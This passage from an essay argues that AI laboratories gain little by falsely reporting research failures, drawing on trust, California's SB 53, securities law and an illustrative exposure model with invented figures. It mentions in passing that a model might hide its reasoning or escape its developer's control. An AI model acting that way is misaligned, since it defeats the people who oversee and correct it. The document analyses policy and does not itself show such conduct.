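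True failures do have clear value for defenders. The paper whose title leaked in November described a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic reported that it had tried and failed to turn this attack into a practical threat. Valsorda took some comfort from this because it suggested the laboratories had examined the new standards and found nothing worse.

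### Why a false dead end is harder to keep up

The argument for publicizing a false dead end works only if every premise holds, and the earlier evidence casts doubt on most of them. Most drug companies carried on even after a true report of a close rival's failure. Companies also seem to respond less to stigma than academics do. A laboratory that discredited a dangerous method with commercial value might therefore drive away academics who would have studied the dangers, while companies continued to develop the method.

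High retest costs would help protect a false report at first, since few groups could check a failure at the largest scale. But those are the groups the laboratory most needs to deceive. The costs also fall as models improve, so the laboratory needs new excuses every year or two. Adding detail makes the report more persuasive but also gives suspicious readers more to check.

The laboratory's own products can also make the result harder to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A company that had called such attacks hopeless would struggle to explain why its models refused to help with them. If it left the models unrestricted to keep its claim believable, a customer might use one to find the result.

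Staff would have to write the false report, invent or select the data, answer questions at conferences and watch former colleagues waste time on it. An employee who might be comfortable keeping a secret could still object to doing this.

The mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur tried something similar after it struck rich copper and zinc ore near Timmins, Ontario, in November 1963. According to a federal appeals court's account in 1968, the company concealed the drill hole and deliberately drilled a barren one away from the ore while it bought the neighbouring land. The discovery stayed secret until April 1964, when rumours reached the newspapers. It is hard to say how much the barren hole helped keep the secret. But the company needed secrecy for only a few months, and nobody could drill on the land without permission. A laboratory that hides a mathematical idea or a training method cannot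 stop others from looking for it.

### Lost trust in true negative results

If people discover that a laboratory has reported a false dead end, they will doubt its honest reports as well. Much can depend on those reports, as the cryptography disclosures show. The companies' assurance that the new post-quantum standards are unaffected is a negative result, and outsiders cannot fully check it because the findings are secret. Millions of organizations are about to spend money relying on that assurance.

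Some people already had doubts. Wang considered whether the laboratories had found a better attack on the new standards and the NSA had ordered them not to publish it. Wang rejected this, partly because such an order would be foolish if a foreign model could soon find the same attack. If either company had previously pretended that its research had failed in order to protect the public, the suspicion would have been much harder to dismiss. Organizations that shared it might have delayed switching from the weaker systems to the new standards.

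AI safety researchers would have a similar problem. They rely on companies' reports that a model could not complete a dangerous task, or that a method of hiding its reasoning did not work, and few can repeat these tests on unreleased models. A false report might lead them to stop working on defences against something that was possible. If they learned that companies sometimes lied for good reasons, they would have to trust the true reports less too. Most laboratories would lose more than they gained, because they have far more real failures to report than dangerous results to hide.

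Bostrom's worry about adversaries applies more strongly to false dead ends, because a rival who exposes one learns that the hidden result is real, that it is important enough to lie about, and roughly which experiments to run.

### Legal exposure

The law also treats lying differently from silence. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, prohibits developers of the largest AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a deliberate lie would be hard to defend as good faith, even if it was meant to protect the public.

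The law would not cover every false dead end. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These kinds include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a company found that its model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but announced that the model had failed the test, the statement would probably be illegal. The law might not cover a false claim that some training method doesn't work, or a lie about elliptic curves if people would have to carry out any attack themselves.

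SB 53 is more permissive about withholding information. Developers may redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report violations to the authorities, so the people most likely to know that a reported failure was false would have legal protection if they exposed it.

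A $1 million penalty is small for a company of this size, and lawsuits from investors could cost far more. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a company's false public denial of merger talks could be fraudulent if the talks mattered to investors. The court also observed that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it distinguished pure omissions from half-truths, which can still be fraudulent.

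Silence is therefore the safest of the four policies under this rule, provided that the company has no duty to disclose and nobody trades on the secret. Announcing a result without the method carries some risk if the company leaves out something that makes the rest misleading. Falsely reporting a dead end carries the most risk, because a breakthrough can be worth billions to an AI company, and an investor who sold shares after reading that the work had failed would have an obvious complaint. In the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, the appeals court accepted that the company had a legitimate reason to keep quiet while it bought land, but a trial court later found that its press release playing down the rumours was misleading.

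A government could exempt a company from some of these rules, or issue the false report itself, but it could not protect the company's reputation in the same way, especially abroad.

### An illustrative comparison of delay and defence

The choice between these policies often depends on how much time each gives attackers and defenders. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a laboratory finds a weakness in a widely used system. Attackers have a constant chance of finding it each month, with an average wait of m months, and defenders finish replacing the system after F months. The expected time during which attackers know the weakness and the system is still in use is:

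exposure = F − m(1 − e^(−F/m))

| Policy | Attackers' average wait (months) | Defenders finish after (months) | Expected exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 24 | 36 | 17.4 |
| Result without its method | 12 | 15 | 6.4 |
| False dead end, defenders unaffected | 30 | 36 | 15.0 |
| False dead end, defenders relax | 30 | 48 | 24.1 |
| Full publication | 1 | 12 | 11.0 |

Compared with silence, the announcement lets attackers succeed a year sooner, but defenders finish their work 21 months sooner, so exposure falls by almost two-thirds. Exposure is also lower with full publication than with silence, although this measure doesn't count how many more attackers would know about the weakness.

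The false dead end makes attackers wait six months longer. If defenders ignore the report, exposure is about 2.3 months lower than under silence. But defenders read the same report, and some will take it as a reason to postpone expensive work. If they finish just over three months later than under silence, the delay cancels the benefit.

These results depend on a defence that people can speed up. Suppose instead that the defence takes ten years, perhaps because it requires new vaccines and factories, and that a public announcement would shorten this by only ten months while still halving the attackers' wait. Expected exposure would then be about 96 months under silence and 98 after the announcement, so silence would be slightly better. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions favour withholding in cases like this.

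A false dead end would look better still, at about 91 months, if it added six months to the attackers' wait and had no effect on defenders. But a six-month delay to a ten-year defensive programme would cancel that advantage, even before counting lawsuits or lost trust.
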